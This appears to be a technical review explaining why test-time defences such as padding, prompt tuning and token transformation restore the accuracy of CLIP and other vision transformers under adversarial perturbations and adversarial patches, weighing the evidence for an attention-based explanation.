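# Why input preprocessing and test-time adaptation restore the accuracy of vision transformers under adversarial attack

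## Vision transformers, adversarial attacks and defences applied at the input

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that splits an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, using self-attention to let each patch draw information from every other. Like other image networks, ViTs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker chooses so that the model misclassifies it. Some defences retrain the model on attacked images. Others avoid this retraining and act when an image arrives. Input preprocessing alters the image before the model processes it, while test-time adaptation adjusts the image, a prompt or a few parameters for that one input, without labels.

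Defences applied at the input recover more accuracy than one might expect, and it is not obvious why. In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP ViT-B/32, a model trained on image-text pairs whose image encoder is a vision transformer. They used eight datasets, including pets, cars, textures and satellite pictures. Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images classified correctly, averaged 57.4%. Robust accuracy, the same share for attacked images, averaged 0.0%. A defence that adds a border around the image and leaves the model's weights unchanged raised robust accuracy to 39.7%. Averaging the predictions over randomly altered copies of the image raised it to 34.3%. The attacked images therefore still held enough information for many right answers, and the model could use it without any change to its weights.

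The size of the recovery depends heavily on the test. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) used a different defence to raise the same model's accuracy from 0.07% to 61.04% on twelve datasets, but they attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly and left the rest unperturbed. They also used a shorter attack in their main test. The test-time counterattack, an older defence, scores 6.8% in the comparison by Li and colleagues and 23.3% in the one by Malik, Aremu and colleagues, for the same model and nominal attack strength, so figures are best compared within one paper.

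### Patches, tokens and attention

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The model splits an image into square patches. In the label ViT-B/32, B is the size of the model (Base) and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which gives a vector of 768 numbers called a token. It adds a learned position vector to each token. It also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts with no information from the image and gathers it from the patches layer by layer, and the model makes its prediction from this token's final state.

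In each layer the model computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the output is

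Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax stops responding to small changes. A Base model runs twelve of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each of its twelve layers. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the token, so its previous content also passes to the next step.

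In a convolutional network, the older design for images, information spreads between neighbouring pixels and travels further with each layer. Self-attention can connect any two parts of the image in a single layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already drew on much of the image. A disturbance in a corner of the background can therefore reach the class token in the first layer.

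Much of the later argument turns on the fact that an attention output has two ingredients, the weights and the values they multiply. Write the output for the class token as z = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is that token's value. An attack changes the pixels, hence the tokens, hence both ingredients. If primes mark the attacked image, the change in the output splits exactly into two sums:

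z′ − z = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ + Σⱼ a′ⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

The left-hand sum is the harm done by changing the attention weights, and the right-hand sum is the harm done by corrupting the values they multiply. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch, so it contains only the a's. An attention shift, the change in that map between a clean image and its attacked version, therefore gives information about only the left-hand sum. In principle, an attack could do all its damage through the values while the map hardly changed.

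In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of each weighted vector in BERT, a language transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two passages drew very large weights but contributed little to the output, because its transformed vectors were short. The larger the marker's weight, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). They did not test images, but the arithmetic is the same in a vision transformer, where a patch with weight 0.5 and a value of length 0.1 adds less than a patch with weight 0.1 and a value of length 2.

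A vision transformer also has no single attention map. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads produces 144 sets of attention weights for each image, so making one picture requires selecting from them or merging them. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) uses attention rollout, a common method that multiplies the attention weights through the layers without using the value vectors.

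### How CLIP classifies an image

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training pulled the feature vectors of matching images and captions together. To classify a picture, one writes a short prompt for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and obtains a text feature g(c) for each class c. The image encoder supplies the image feature f. CLIP compares f with every g(c) by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and converts the results into probabilities:

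p(c) = exp(cos(f, g(c)) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f, g(k)) / τ)

Li and colleagues note that the temperature τ is typically 0.01. This small value makes the probabilities very sensitive to differences in cosine similarity: a lead of 0.02 makes one class about seven times as probable as another. The model predicts the class with the highest similarity.

An attack on the image does not change the text features, so the error must come from a change in the image's feature vector f. Much of the research therefore tracks feature drift, the distance that a perturbation of the image moves f.

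### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An attacker who has the model's weights looks for the change δ to an image x that makes the model do worst on the true class y, within a limit on the size of the change:

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here L is the classification loss, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability, and the limit ε is the perturbation budget. The figures at the start use ε = 4/255, which means each colour value can change by at most 4 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum, or about 1.6% of the range.

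The standard way to search for an adversarial image is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has exceeded the budget back to its limit, and repeats. Li and colleagues ran 100 such steps and Malik and colleagues ran ten in their main test. The objective has no term for attention, fine detail or any particular wrong class, so any pattern in an attacked image's attention map is a by-product of raising the loss. This is one reason to be cautious about calling that pattern the cause of the error.

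Undefended CLIP fails under perturbations much smaller than 4/255. In a comparison in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), ten attack steps at 1/255 reduce the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 52.0% to 0.0% on a dataset of car models, from 65.5% to 1.1% on flowers, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 1.0% over sixteen datasets at the same budget for ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches.

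### What the defences change

Retraining a model to resist attacks takes a lot of computation and often lowers its accuracy on clean images. Malik and colleagues tested TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, and found that it classified 43.15% of clean images correctly, compared with 66.52% for the original. Under attacks with a perturbation size of 4/255, its accuracy was only 4.73%. These drawbacks partly explain the interest in defences applied to the input at test time.

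Fu and Zhang list what each method alters. Grouping the methods by what they alter, and separating fixed changes to the image from random ones, gives five kinds.

Fixed preprocessing applies the same operation to every image. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested several such operations. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its three-by-three neighbourhood. Non-local means averages similar patches from different parts of the image, on the assumption that their noise cancels. Total variation minimisation flattens small fluctuations but keeps edges, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Cropping two pixels from each side and rescaling moves the pixels, which may spoil a pattern that the attacker fitted to their exact positions.

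Random preprocessing samples a new alteration each time, such as Gaussian noise, a random crop or a colour change. Each altered copy is called a view, and a defence may classify one view or pool the predictions over many. Standard diffusion purification is also a form of random preprocessing. *TARO* (2026) describes it as adding Gaussian noise to the image and then reconstructing a picture with a generative model, to bring the input back towards natural images.

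A defence can use the attacker's own method, optimising a change to the image. The test-time counterattack searches for an additional perturbation that moves the image's feature as far as possible from its position after the attack, out of what *ATAC* (2025) calls a "toxic region" of feature space. Wang and colleagues' defence takes two gradient steps away from the attacked feature and then one step towards the region that clean images occupy.

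Prompt adaptation leaves the image unchanged and alters the text prompt, or learned vectors fed in alongside the image. R-TPT, a widely used example, makes many views of the image, selects those with confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to make each of these predictions more confident. It then combines the views, giving more weight to those whose features are close to those of other views. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, R-TPT reached 35.3% accuracy under attack, only one percentage point above plain averaging, but it kept clean accuracy at 57.3%, while averaging lowered it to 50.1%.

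A corrected feature vector leaves both inputs alone and intervenes after the image encoder. Malik and colleagues encode ten noisy copies of the image, average their features into an anchor m, and replace the original feature f with

f + α(m − f)

With α = 1 the result is the average over noisy views, so this kind of defence is close to random preprocessing. The method uses α = 2, which moves the feature to the anchor and the same distance beyond it, and sets the noise strength separately for each image.

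Several of these methods also run a detector first and intervene only when an image looks attacked. This protects accuracy on clean images, but the detector cannot correct an attacked image, so it does not explain why accuracy recovers.

In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the model alone, as Malik and colleagues did. In a defence-aware, or adaptive, attack, the attacker targets the model and defence together. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that the robustness of defences never tested with such tailored attacks has often been overstated.

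### Five explanations and what would count against each

A method's success does not explain why it works. Noise, for example, might mask the perturbation or push the feature out of a bad spot, and averaging over many noisy copies might cancel their errors. Some of the proposed explanations are compatible with one another, but each could turn out to be false.

1. The attack draws the class token's attention away from the object, and the defence returns it. This would be in trouble if accuracy came back while the attention map stayed displaced, or if an attacked image remained misclassified after someone had put the clean attention weights back in place.

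2. The defence erases the perturbation, above all its fine detail, and the model receives something close to the clean image. Recovery in cases where the defended image lies no nearer to the clean one than the attacked image did would count against it.

3. The attack leaves the image's feature in a fragile position, from which a strong enough disturbance dislodges it, while clean features largely stay put. If attacked features drifted no further than clean ones under strong noise, or drifted far without landing near the right class name, there would be little left of this view. (Weak noise is a poor test, since attacked features can look deceptively stable under it.)

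4. Different views of an attacked image go wrong in different ways, and the right answer wins when a defence combines them. A single view that recovered as much accuracy as dozens together would tell against this. So would views that agreed on the wrong class, and *ATAC* points out that the features of misclassified views can indeed form tight clusters.

5. The defence compresses the space of images: it sends many different inputs to nearly the same output, so that the difference the attacker introduced shrinks, even if the output is no closer to the original picture. Here the distance to measure is the one between the clean and the attacked image after both have passed through the defence, and if that distance stayed as large as before while accuracy returned, compression could not be the reason.

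## The view that defences return displaced attention to the object

Li and colleagues designed test-time padding (TTP), a defence for CLIP that adds a border to attacked images, around the idea that accuracy recovers when attention returns to the object. In their account, an attack moves the model's attention off the object, and a plain border moves it partly back. A border whose colours they optimise for each image moves it back further and removes stray spots of attention elsewhere.

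The idea is somewhat plausible at first. A black border contains no information about the picture it surrounds, so if the model answers correctly after padding, the evidence it uses must already have been in the attacked picture. Misdirected attention would naturally explain why the model missed that evidence before.

### How test-time padding works

TTP begins with a detector. The image encoder F computes the features of the input image, z = F(x), and of the same image with a fixed border added, z_pad = F(P(x)). The detector then computes their cosine similarity, s = cos(z, z_pad).

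Padding moves the features of clean images only a little and those of attacked images a lot. If the cosine similarity s between an image's features before and after padding is above 0.8 (an angle of less than about 37 degrees), TTP treats the image as clean and classifies it unchanged. It applies its defence to all other images.

For each of these, TTP makes 64 views with random resizing, cropping and colour changes, and computes the entropy of CLIP's prediction for each view:

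H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

Like R-TPT, TTP keeps the views with the lowest entropy. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class instead of spreading it over many.

It then puts one and the same trainable border, 32 pixels wide, around the selected views. The border's colour values start at random between 0 and 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, so it is almost black. TTP averages the entropy of the padded views, computes how that average responds to each colour value in the border, and moves the colours one step in the direction that lowers it:

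θ ← θ − η ∇H̄(θ)

Here θ stands for the border's colours, H̄ for the average entropy and η for the step size, which Li and colleagues set to 5. The step favours confident predictions whether or not they are correct, so it helps only if the predictions for the padded views already lean towards the right class.

The final prediction is a weighted average over the selected views. For view i, with its trained border, TTP computes two similarities:

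αᵢ = cos(feature of padded view i, feature of the padded attacked image)

βᵢ = cos(feature of padded view i, feature of the attacked image without a border)

A view's weight grows with αᵢ − βᵢ. Li and colleagues subtract βᵢ because the attack has badly distorted the unpadded feature, so a good view should lie far from it. But a view can be far from that feature and still be wrong, so they also add αᵢ, which gives more weight to views close to the padded image. They reason that the trained border has given that image an attention map much like the clean one. A softmax turns the scores into weights, so a view whose score is 0.3 higher than another's counts only about 1.35 times as much.

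None of these steps uses an attention weight. The detector and the final weighting compare features, and the border is trained using only the model's confidence. Li and colleagues cite attention as their reason for the design, so TTP's accuracy can support their explanation only indirectly.

### How much accuracy comes back

TTP recovers more accuracy in stronger models. Average robust accuracy rises from 39.7% for ViT-B/32 to 42.9% for ViT-B/16 and 51.6% for ViT-L/14, a larger model with patches 14 pixels wide. Without a defence, both stronger models fall to 0.0% under the same 100-step attack at ε = 4/255. The fixed border accounts for most of the recovery, even before its colours are trained. R-TPT, which adds no border, reaches 35.3%, 39.9% and 49.6%, so TTP's advantage shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.0 as the model improves.

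Clean accuracy falls by 0.3 points for ViT-B/32 and 0.2 points for each of the other two, because the detector leaves nearly all clean images unchanged. It sorts 98.5% of images correctly with black borders, 98.7% with white borders and 95.8% with random ones. A random pattern probably disturbs the clean features more than a uniform colour does, pushing some clean images below the threshold.

TTP also works against other ways of computing the perturbation. Li and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool (which looks for a small change that just crosses the boundary to another class) and FGSM (which takes a single step). Averaged over the three, accuracy on flowers is 54.1% with TTP, 51.8% with R-TPT and 2.0% with no defence. On a dataset of textures, the figures are 38.7%, 34.2% and 7.8%.

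Recovery varies a good deal between datasets, and the pattern does not closely match the attention account. If defences work by returning attention to the object, they should work best on images with a distinct object. The results on Caltech101, a dataset of object pictures, fit this prediction, since the defended ViT-B/32 classifies 81.8% of images correctly, or nine-tenths of its clean accuracy. The satellite images, which lack a distinct object, also fit, with only about two-fifths of clean accuracy recovered. But the model recovers three-quarters of its clean accuracy on textures, which mostly fill the frame and have no background, and only half on cars. This is not a fair test, since the 196 car models differ in small details that any disturbance may destroy, but it does suggest that the presence of an object is not the main influence on how much accuracy is recovered.

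A defence can achieve this much recovery without adding a border. *T-VSS* (2026) describes one that corrects the image's feature directly and reaches 41.0% on ViT-B/32, 1.3 points more than TTP in the same comparison. An advocate of the attention account could reply that this correction repairs the damage at a later stage. It may, but then the success of padding does not by itself show that attention was what needed repair.

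### Border width and the size of the picture

As the most direct support for their hypothesis, Li and colleagues cite an experiment that varies the width of the border. On textures, with ViT-B/32, robust accuracy rises as the border widens, peaks at a moderate width and then falls. They attribute the rise to attention recovering and the fall to the border spoiling the picture's layout. The detector behaves similarly. Widening a black border lowers the similarity s for attacked images and changes it little for clean ones, but the gap between the two narrows once the border becomes very wide.

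One would expect accuracy to rise and then fall under almost any disturbance, such as increasing blur, that damages the perturbation before it damages the object. To favour attention over the alternative explanations, the experiment would have to show that the attention map is closest to the clean one at the width where accuracy peaks. Li and colleagues plot similarity, detection accuracy and robust accuracy, but not attention.

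The interpretation also depends heavily on whether adding the border shrinks the picture inside it. A 32-pixel border on every side turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into one of 288 by 288, and Li and colleagues do not state, in the paper or its supplement, whether they then shrink the result back to 224 by 224.

The 288-pixel image is probably shrunk before it reaches the model. ViT-B/32 has learned position vectors for a grid of 49 patches, and an image of that size would have 81. Someone would have to interpolate new position vectors, but Li and colleagues describe TTP as needing no modification of the model. This is an inference from how the model works, since they don't specify whether the image is shrunk.

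If they do shrink the padded image, the picture ends up at about 78% of its former width. Each new pixel then blends several old ones, which weakens any pattern that depends on differences between neighbouring pixels. The content that used to fill a 32-pixel patch now spans about 25 pixels, so the patches no longer contain the combinations of pixels for which the attacker computed the perturbation. *SmoothShift* (2026) bases its defence on these two effects, combining local smoothing, which disrupts finely optimised patterns, with spatial transformations, which change how the picture lines up with the encoder's patches. It mainly studies larger models that generate text about images, but it also reports gains on eight classification datasets for CLIP models fine-tuned to resist attacks. Padding followed by shrinking would have both effects. The attention map might well return to the object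 in that case, because the perturbation had lost its effect.

This reading also gives a simple explanation of the border-width curve. A 32-pixel border shrinks the picture to 78% of its width and a 64-pixel border to 64%. As the border widens, the picture becomes coarser and loses first the perturbation and then the texture.

If they do not shrink it, the attention account is in a much stronger position, at least for two of the three models. A 32-pixel border is exactly one patch wide for ViT-B/32 and two for ViT-B/16. Each patch of the picture would keep its pixels, perturbation included, and the recovery could not come from erasing or realigning anything. (For ViT-L/14, 32 is not a multiple of the patch width, and the picture would start four pixels into a patch.)

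Even then the border would have to act by an indirect route. In the first layer, the weight that the class token gives to patch j is

aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

where uⱼ is the score of the class token's query with that patch's key. Border patches add terms to the sum in the denominator. This reduces the weight on every patch of the picture by the same factor, and the ratio between any two of them stays at exp(uᵢ − uⱼ). A border alone therefore cannot transfer weight from the background to the object in that layer. The transfer would have to come from the changed position vectors, which alter the keys, or from later layers, after the patches have exchanged information with the border.

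Li and colleagues do not report two simple controls that would help to settle the matter: shrinking and re-enlarging the attacked image without adding a border, and adding a border of whole patches without shrinking the image.

### What the attention maps show

The direct evidence about attention consists of examples. The opening figure of Li and colleagues' paper compares attention maps for the clean image, the attacked image, the attacked image with a random border and the attacked image with a trained border. In these maps, the attack moves attention away from the object, the random border partly brings it back, and the trained border returns it to the right regions with less noise around them. The main text doesn't report a statistic over a dataset, such as the average share of attention that falls on the object, or compare images that the defence corrects with images that it fails to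 correct. A few chosen maps can show that attention sometimes moves as the hypothesis requires, but not how often.

Two examples in the supplement by Li and colleagues are more informative than the maps in the main text. The first uses borders on one side only, or on the top and left. These draw the model's attention towards the added strip, and Li and colleagues report a noticeable drop in robustness. This is the closest their work comes to an intervention on attention. The evidence would be stronger if they gave figures for the drop, and a one-sided border also moves the picture off centre, which could itself reduce robustness.

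In the other example, the detector fails. When the object fills nearly the whole frame, the attack still distorts the attention map, but the attention stays within the object. Padding then changes the feature only slightly, and the detector classifies the attacked image as clean. Since the attack reduces accuracy to almost zero on every dataset, the model presumably misclassifies many such images while its attention is on the object. If so, moving attention off the object is at most one way an attack succeeds. A defender of the hypothesis would have to say that attention has moved to the wrong part of the object, which is a weaker claim and harder to check by looking at maps.

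### Using attention to guide the defence

A second line of support comes from a defence that does read attention weights. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) presents attention-guided test-time prompt tuning (A-TPT), which uses an attention map to decide where to alter the image and which views to rely on. It is designed for tasks where classes differ in small details, such as dog breeds. Random alterations easily destroy these details, so the defence has to locate them in order to protect them, even though the image has already fooled the model.

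Their starting map is gradient attention rollout. This method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a class score with respect to that weight, discards negative values, averages over the heads and combines the layers. Hai and colleagues found that under attack it produces scattered, isolated peaks. They replaced the gradient for each attention weight with a single number for each token:

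wᵥ ∝ max(0, Tᵥ · ∂S/∂Tᵥ)

Tᵥ is the vector of token v as it enters the layer, and S is the class score. The product estimates how much the token contributes to that score. A-TPT multiplies all the attention that token v receives by wᵥ, so the result also reflects whether the token's content matters to the output. A-TPT uses only the last two layers because the earlier ones add noise.

Hai and colleagues' proof does not quite establish that the new weights are more stable under attack. They show that an attacker with budget ε can change the old gradient by an amount proportional to ε and the new weight by at most a constant times ε, but they do not compare the constants. The case for the new map therefore depends on the experiments.

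A-TPT uses the map twice. First, it makes two versions of each view: a mild one, b, with only a flip and a central crop, and a heavily altered one, x̃. It marks the fifth of the locations with the highest attention and mixes the two versions with a strength λ that depends on whether a location is in that fifth:

x = (1 − λ) b + λ x̃

A-TPT selects the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, tunes the text prompt for one step, and then uses attention again to weight the views' predictions. It computes the total variation (TV) of each view's attention map, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring patches, and weights the view's prediction in proportion to exp(−TV). A smooth, compact map has low total variation and so gets a large weight. Hai and colleagues interpret a fragmented map as a sign that the view shows mostly background or that the attack has corrupted it.

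A-TPT reaches a robust accuracy of 40.3% with ViT-B/32 and 45.7% with ViT-B/16, which is 0.6 and 2.8 points more than TTP under the same attack and on the same eight datasets. Hai and colleagues do not compare A-TPT with TTP, but both papers report the same figures for R-TPT, so the results should be comparable. A-TPT's clean accuracy is slightly above that of undefended CLIP, at 58.6% and 63.0%.

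Their ablation on ViT-B/16 separates the contribution of the attention map from the rest:

| Attention map | Guides the alterations | Weights the views | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 31.8% | 58.4% |
| Standard | yes | yes | 32.3% | 59.1% |
| Refined | no | yes | 38.1% | 62.4% |
| Refined | yes | no | 41.6% | 62.7% |
| Refined | yes | yes | 45.7% | 63.0% |

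Attention guidance adds half a point with the standard map, while the same two steps add 13.9 points with the refined map. This is the best quantitative evidence so far that information about attention helps a defence, because only the map changes. Yet the defence recovers 31.8 of the 45.7 points without attention guidance, and R-TPT reaches 39.9% without it. The ablation also lacks a control with a fixed map that favours the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the object. Such a map would be smooth and an attack could not change it. Without this control, one cannot tell how much of the gain depends on finding the object in each image.

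Hai and colleagues say that A-TPT protects high-attention regions and varies the rest, but their listed settings would do the opposite. They set λ to 0.8 in high-attention regions and 0.2 elsewhere, and in their equation a larger λ gives more weight to the heavily altered version. The two values, or the two terms of the equation, may have been swapped in print. If neither was, the 9.8 points that guided alteration adds when used alone would support a different explanation, that the defence works by disrupting the perturbation in high-attention regions.

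Another check is to reduce the number of views. On the pets dataset with ViT-B/16, cutting the views from 64 to 16 lowers robust accuracy only from 70.5% to 69.8%. If A-TPT still keeps a tenth of them, only one or two remain, too few for attention weighting to make much difference. The small drop would then mean that the weighting contributes little on this dataset, although it adds about four points on average across all eight.

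A-TPT also complicates TTP's premise. Li and colleagues show attention leaving the object under attack, whereas Hai and colleagues show a refined map that stays on the object across different views of the same attacked image. Both use CLIP vision transformers and the same attack budget. Their maps may differ because the two groups drew them differently, since a model with 144 sets of attention weights can produce maps that disagree. Hai and colleagues also compute their maps on views they have already cropped and sometimes flipped, which could itself have weakened the attack. In either case, the attacked model still holds usable information about where the object is. That makes it more plausible that the model fails because of what it extracts from the object's location, not because it has lost the object.

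Hai and colleagues also tested a CLIP model whose image encoder is ResNet50, a convolutional network with a single attention layer at the very end. On ImageNet and four variants of it, a one-step attack at 1/255 reduces average accuracy to 0.3%. Averaging over views raises it to 29.5%, R-TPT to 35.4% and A-TPT to 35.8%. The attack is far weaker than the one on the vision transformers, so the sizes of the recoveries are not comparable. But test-time defences still restore accuracy in a network that has self-attention only in its last layer, and attention guidance adds only 0.4 points to R-TPT's result there.

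## Adversarial patches, which draw attention to themselves

The best evidence for the attention account comes from a different kind of attack. The attacker repaints one small region of the image in any colours, rather than changing every pixel slightly. The repainted region, called an adversarial patch, is plainly visible, like a sticker. The squares that vision transformers turn into tokens are also called "patches", but we call them "squares" here to avoid confusion.

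Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, proposed that an adversarial patch fools a vision transformer by drawing attention to itself. This differs usefully from TTP's account because the attention goes to a specific place, the patch, and most of the image remains clean.

### How a patch captures attention

Suppose the repainted region fills exactly one square, number m. In the first layer, the model computes the key kₘ and the value vₘ from that square's pixels alone, so the attacker controls both. The queries, keys and values of the other squares do not change. Token i's score for square m is qᵢ·kₘ / √d, and column m of the attention matrix holds the resulting weight each token gives to square m.

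*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why an attacker can attract many queries with a single key. The queries can lie close together in one cluster, with the keys in another some distance away. Moving kₘ towards the queries then raises its score with nearly all of them at once, so the whole of column m grows. Training also makes the scores sensitive to such a move. In the first layer of a ViT-B, the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 61 after training, compared with 0.8 before.

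As the class token's weight on square m approaches 1, the token's attention output Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ approaches vₘ. The patch's value, which the attacker also chose, then outweighs the contribution from the rest of the image. vₘ also enters the other tokens' outputs, which carry it into the next layer. When Lovisotto and colleagues attacked the attention scores directly, patches covering 0.5% of the image could reduce a ViT's ImageNet accuracy to 0%.

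Ordinary attacks rely less on changing the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two ways in which a small change to the tokens alters an attention output, and found that the effect through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller than the effect through the values. Gradient methods such as PGD therefore work mainly through the values, as if the weights were almost constant. Capture of attention by an ordinary patch attack therefore has to be shown in each case. It remains possible because the comparison concerns small changes to a natural image, and an attacker with no limit on pixel values can make much larger ones.

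### What one repainted square can do

Gu and colleagues compared DeiT, a vision transformer trained with heavy data augmentation, with ResNet, a convolutional network. They trained both the same way and paired models of similar size and clean accuracy: DeiT-small (79.9%) with ResNet50 (78.8%), and DeiT-tiny (72.2%) with ResNet18 (69.4%). DeiT divides each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. The attack fills chosen squares with noise and adjusts the noise for up to 10,000 steps to lower the probability of the true class. The fooling rate is the share of images that a model misclassifies after the attack, counting only images that both models classified correctly before it.

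| Squares repainted | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

Adversarial patches fool DeiT-small more often than ResNet50, but natural corruptions fool it less often. When Gu and colleagues applied blur, noise and other natural corruptions to 96 of the 196 squares, they fooled DeiT-small on 7.4% of images and ResNet50 on 18.2%. The attention maps suggest a reason for both results, since DeiT gives little weight to naturally corrupted squares on the object and a lot to adversarial ones.

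The measurements of attention are weaker evidence than the maps. Gu and colleagues calculated how strongly the prediction responds to each pixel (the gradient) and added up the responses within the attacked square. That square accounts for 1.98% of the total in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50, while an even share would be 0.51%. The square therefore has about four times its even share of influence in DeiT-small, but most of the influence still comes from the rest of the image. Their mathematical argument makes the much stronger assumption that the attacked square has an attention weight close to 1. Both can be true, because pixel gradients are not attention weights, but the figures support partial capture of attention better than complete capture.

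A comparison of architectures also suggests that attention contributes to the vulnerability. Mixer-base divides the image into squares as a ViT does, but processes them with feed-forward layers instead of attention. Repainting one square fools it on 31.4% of images, about the same as ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, is also about as robust as the convolutional networks. However, these models differ in other ways that can greatly affect robustness. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues report that a ResNet18, which has no attention, was fooled on 51.3% of images with one normalisation technique and 71.1% after a second was added.

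### Moving the patch by one pixel

Gu and colleagues then moved patches that had been computed for one position. After a one-pixel shift, the patches fooled DeiT-small on only 0.27% of images. After a 16-pixel shift, which places the patch exactly over the next square, the rate was 8.4%. For DeiT-tiny, the rates were 2.5% and 29.2%.

The model multiplies every square by the same learned matrix, so a patch moved to exactly fill another square produces the same token there except for the position vector. A one-pixel shift multiplies almost every pixel by different weights. Gu and colleagues conclude that a moved patch can still attract attention only if it is aligned with a square. But alignment restores both the patch's key and its value, so the experiment does not separate the effect of attracting attention from the harm done by the patch's contents.

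The patch also loses its effect on ResNet50 when shifted by one pixel, with the fooling rate falling to 0.06%. At 16 pixels, some of the effect returns in DeiT, while ResNet50's rate reaches only 0.31%. Even in DeiT-small, the patch keeps only about a seventh of its original effect, assuming that the two rates have the same base.

Misalignment also does not protect the model in general. Gu and colleagues computed a patch for a random position, where it could straddle several squares, and it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images. But given the one-pixel result, misalignment probably accounts for part of the recovery when a defence resizes or crops an image after the attack, whether or not the attention map changes.

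### Dividing the scores by a temperature

If capture causes the error, weakening it should restore the right answer. Gu and colleagues tested this by dividing every attention score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

If one of 196 squares has an attention score of 8 and the others have scores of 0, that square receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 195), or 94%, of the attention weight at a softmax temperature of T = 1. Its effective score falls to 6.15 at T = 1.3, which reduces its weight to 71%, and at T = 2 its weight is 22%. If its score were 4 instead of 8, its weight would be 22% at T = 1 and 10% at T = 1.3.

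Changing the attention weights directly tests the attention account better than any defence that alters the picture, because the pixels stay the same, perturbation included. In the first layer, only these weights change, while the queries, keys and values stay the same. In later layers the values change too, because the first layer's output has changed. Padding, by contrast, can alter the pixels, the alignment and the attention all at once.

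Fooling rates fell for both DeiT models, and clean accuracy barely fell. The same change helped LeViT, which combines convolution with attention, but made little difference to Swin, where a single square is less able to dominate attention. This fits the attention account well. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures only up to 1.3, and in the example that temperature leaves a fully captured token with 71% of its weight on the patch. If such a mild change helps, capture was probably partial to begin with, or small reductions add up over the layers.

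The test has an important gap because Gu and colleagues do not state whether they computed new patches for each temperature or reused those computed at T = 1. A patch that fails when moved by one pixel might also fail after any small change to the model, whether or not the change affects attention. Computing new patches for each temperature would remove this objection, as would a control that changed the values by a similar amount and left the weights alone.

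### How STRAP-ViT transforms suspect tokens

In the more recent *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe patches as hijacking self-attention. Their defence acts on the tokens just before the first attention layer and requires no retraining.

It starts by turning each token into a probability distribution. A softmax over the token's channels, the numbers that make up its vector, gives a distribution p. The defence compares p with a reference q, the average distribution at the same position over a set of clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

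JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, as in TTP's measure of confidence. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows to log 2 when they do not overlap. Its square root is the token's suspicion score. Tokens that cover part of an adversarial patch tend to score higher. The defence selects the K tokens with the highest scores, where K is 2, 4 or 8.

Each selected token then goes through a random combination of three operations, in random order. One pulls the token's vector back inside a ball of fixed radius, which limits extreme channels, another shrinks and shifts the vector, and the third replaces it with its own softmax. The model then processes the altered and untouched tokens together as usual. Because these operations also destroy legitimate information, K has to stay small.

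Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet against several patch attacks. In one of them, LaVAN, the patch need not overlap the main object and can cover as little as 2% of the image, according to *Filtered-ViT* (2025).

| Attack | Patch size in pixels | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial Patch | 40 × 40 | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Adversarial Patch | 50 × 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% |
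| LaVAN | 40 × 40 | 7.4% | 79.2% |
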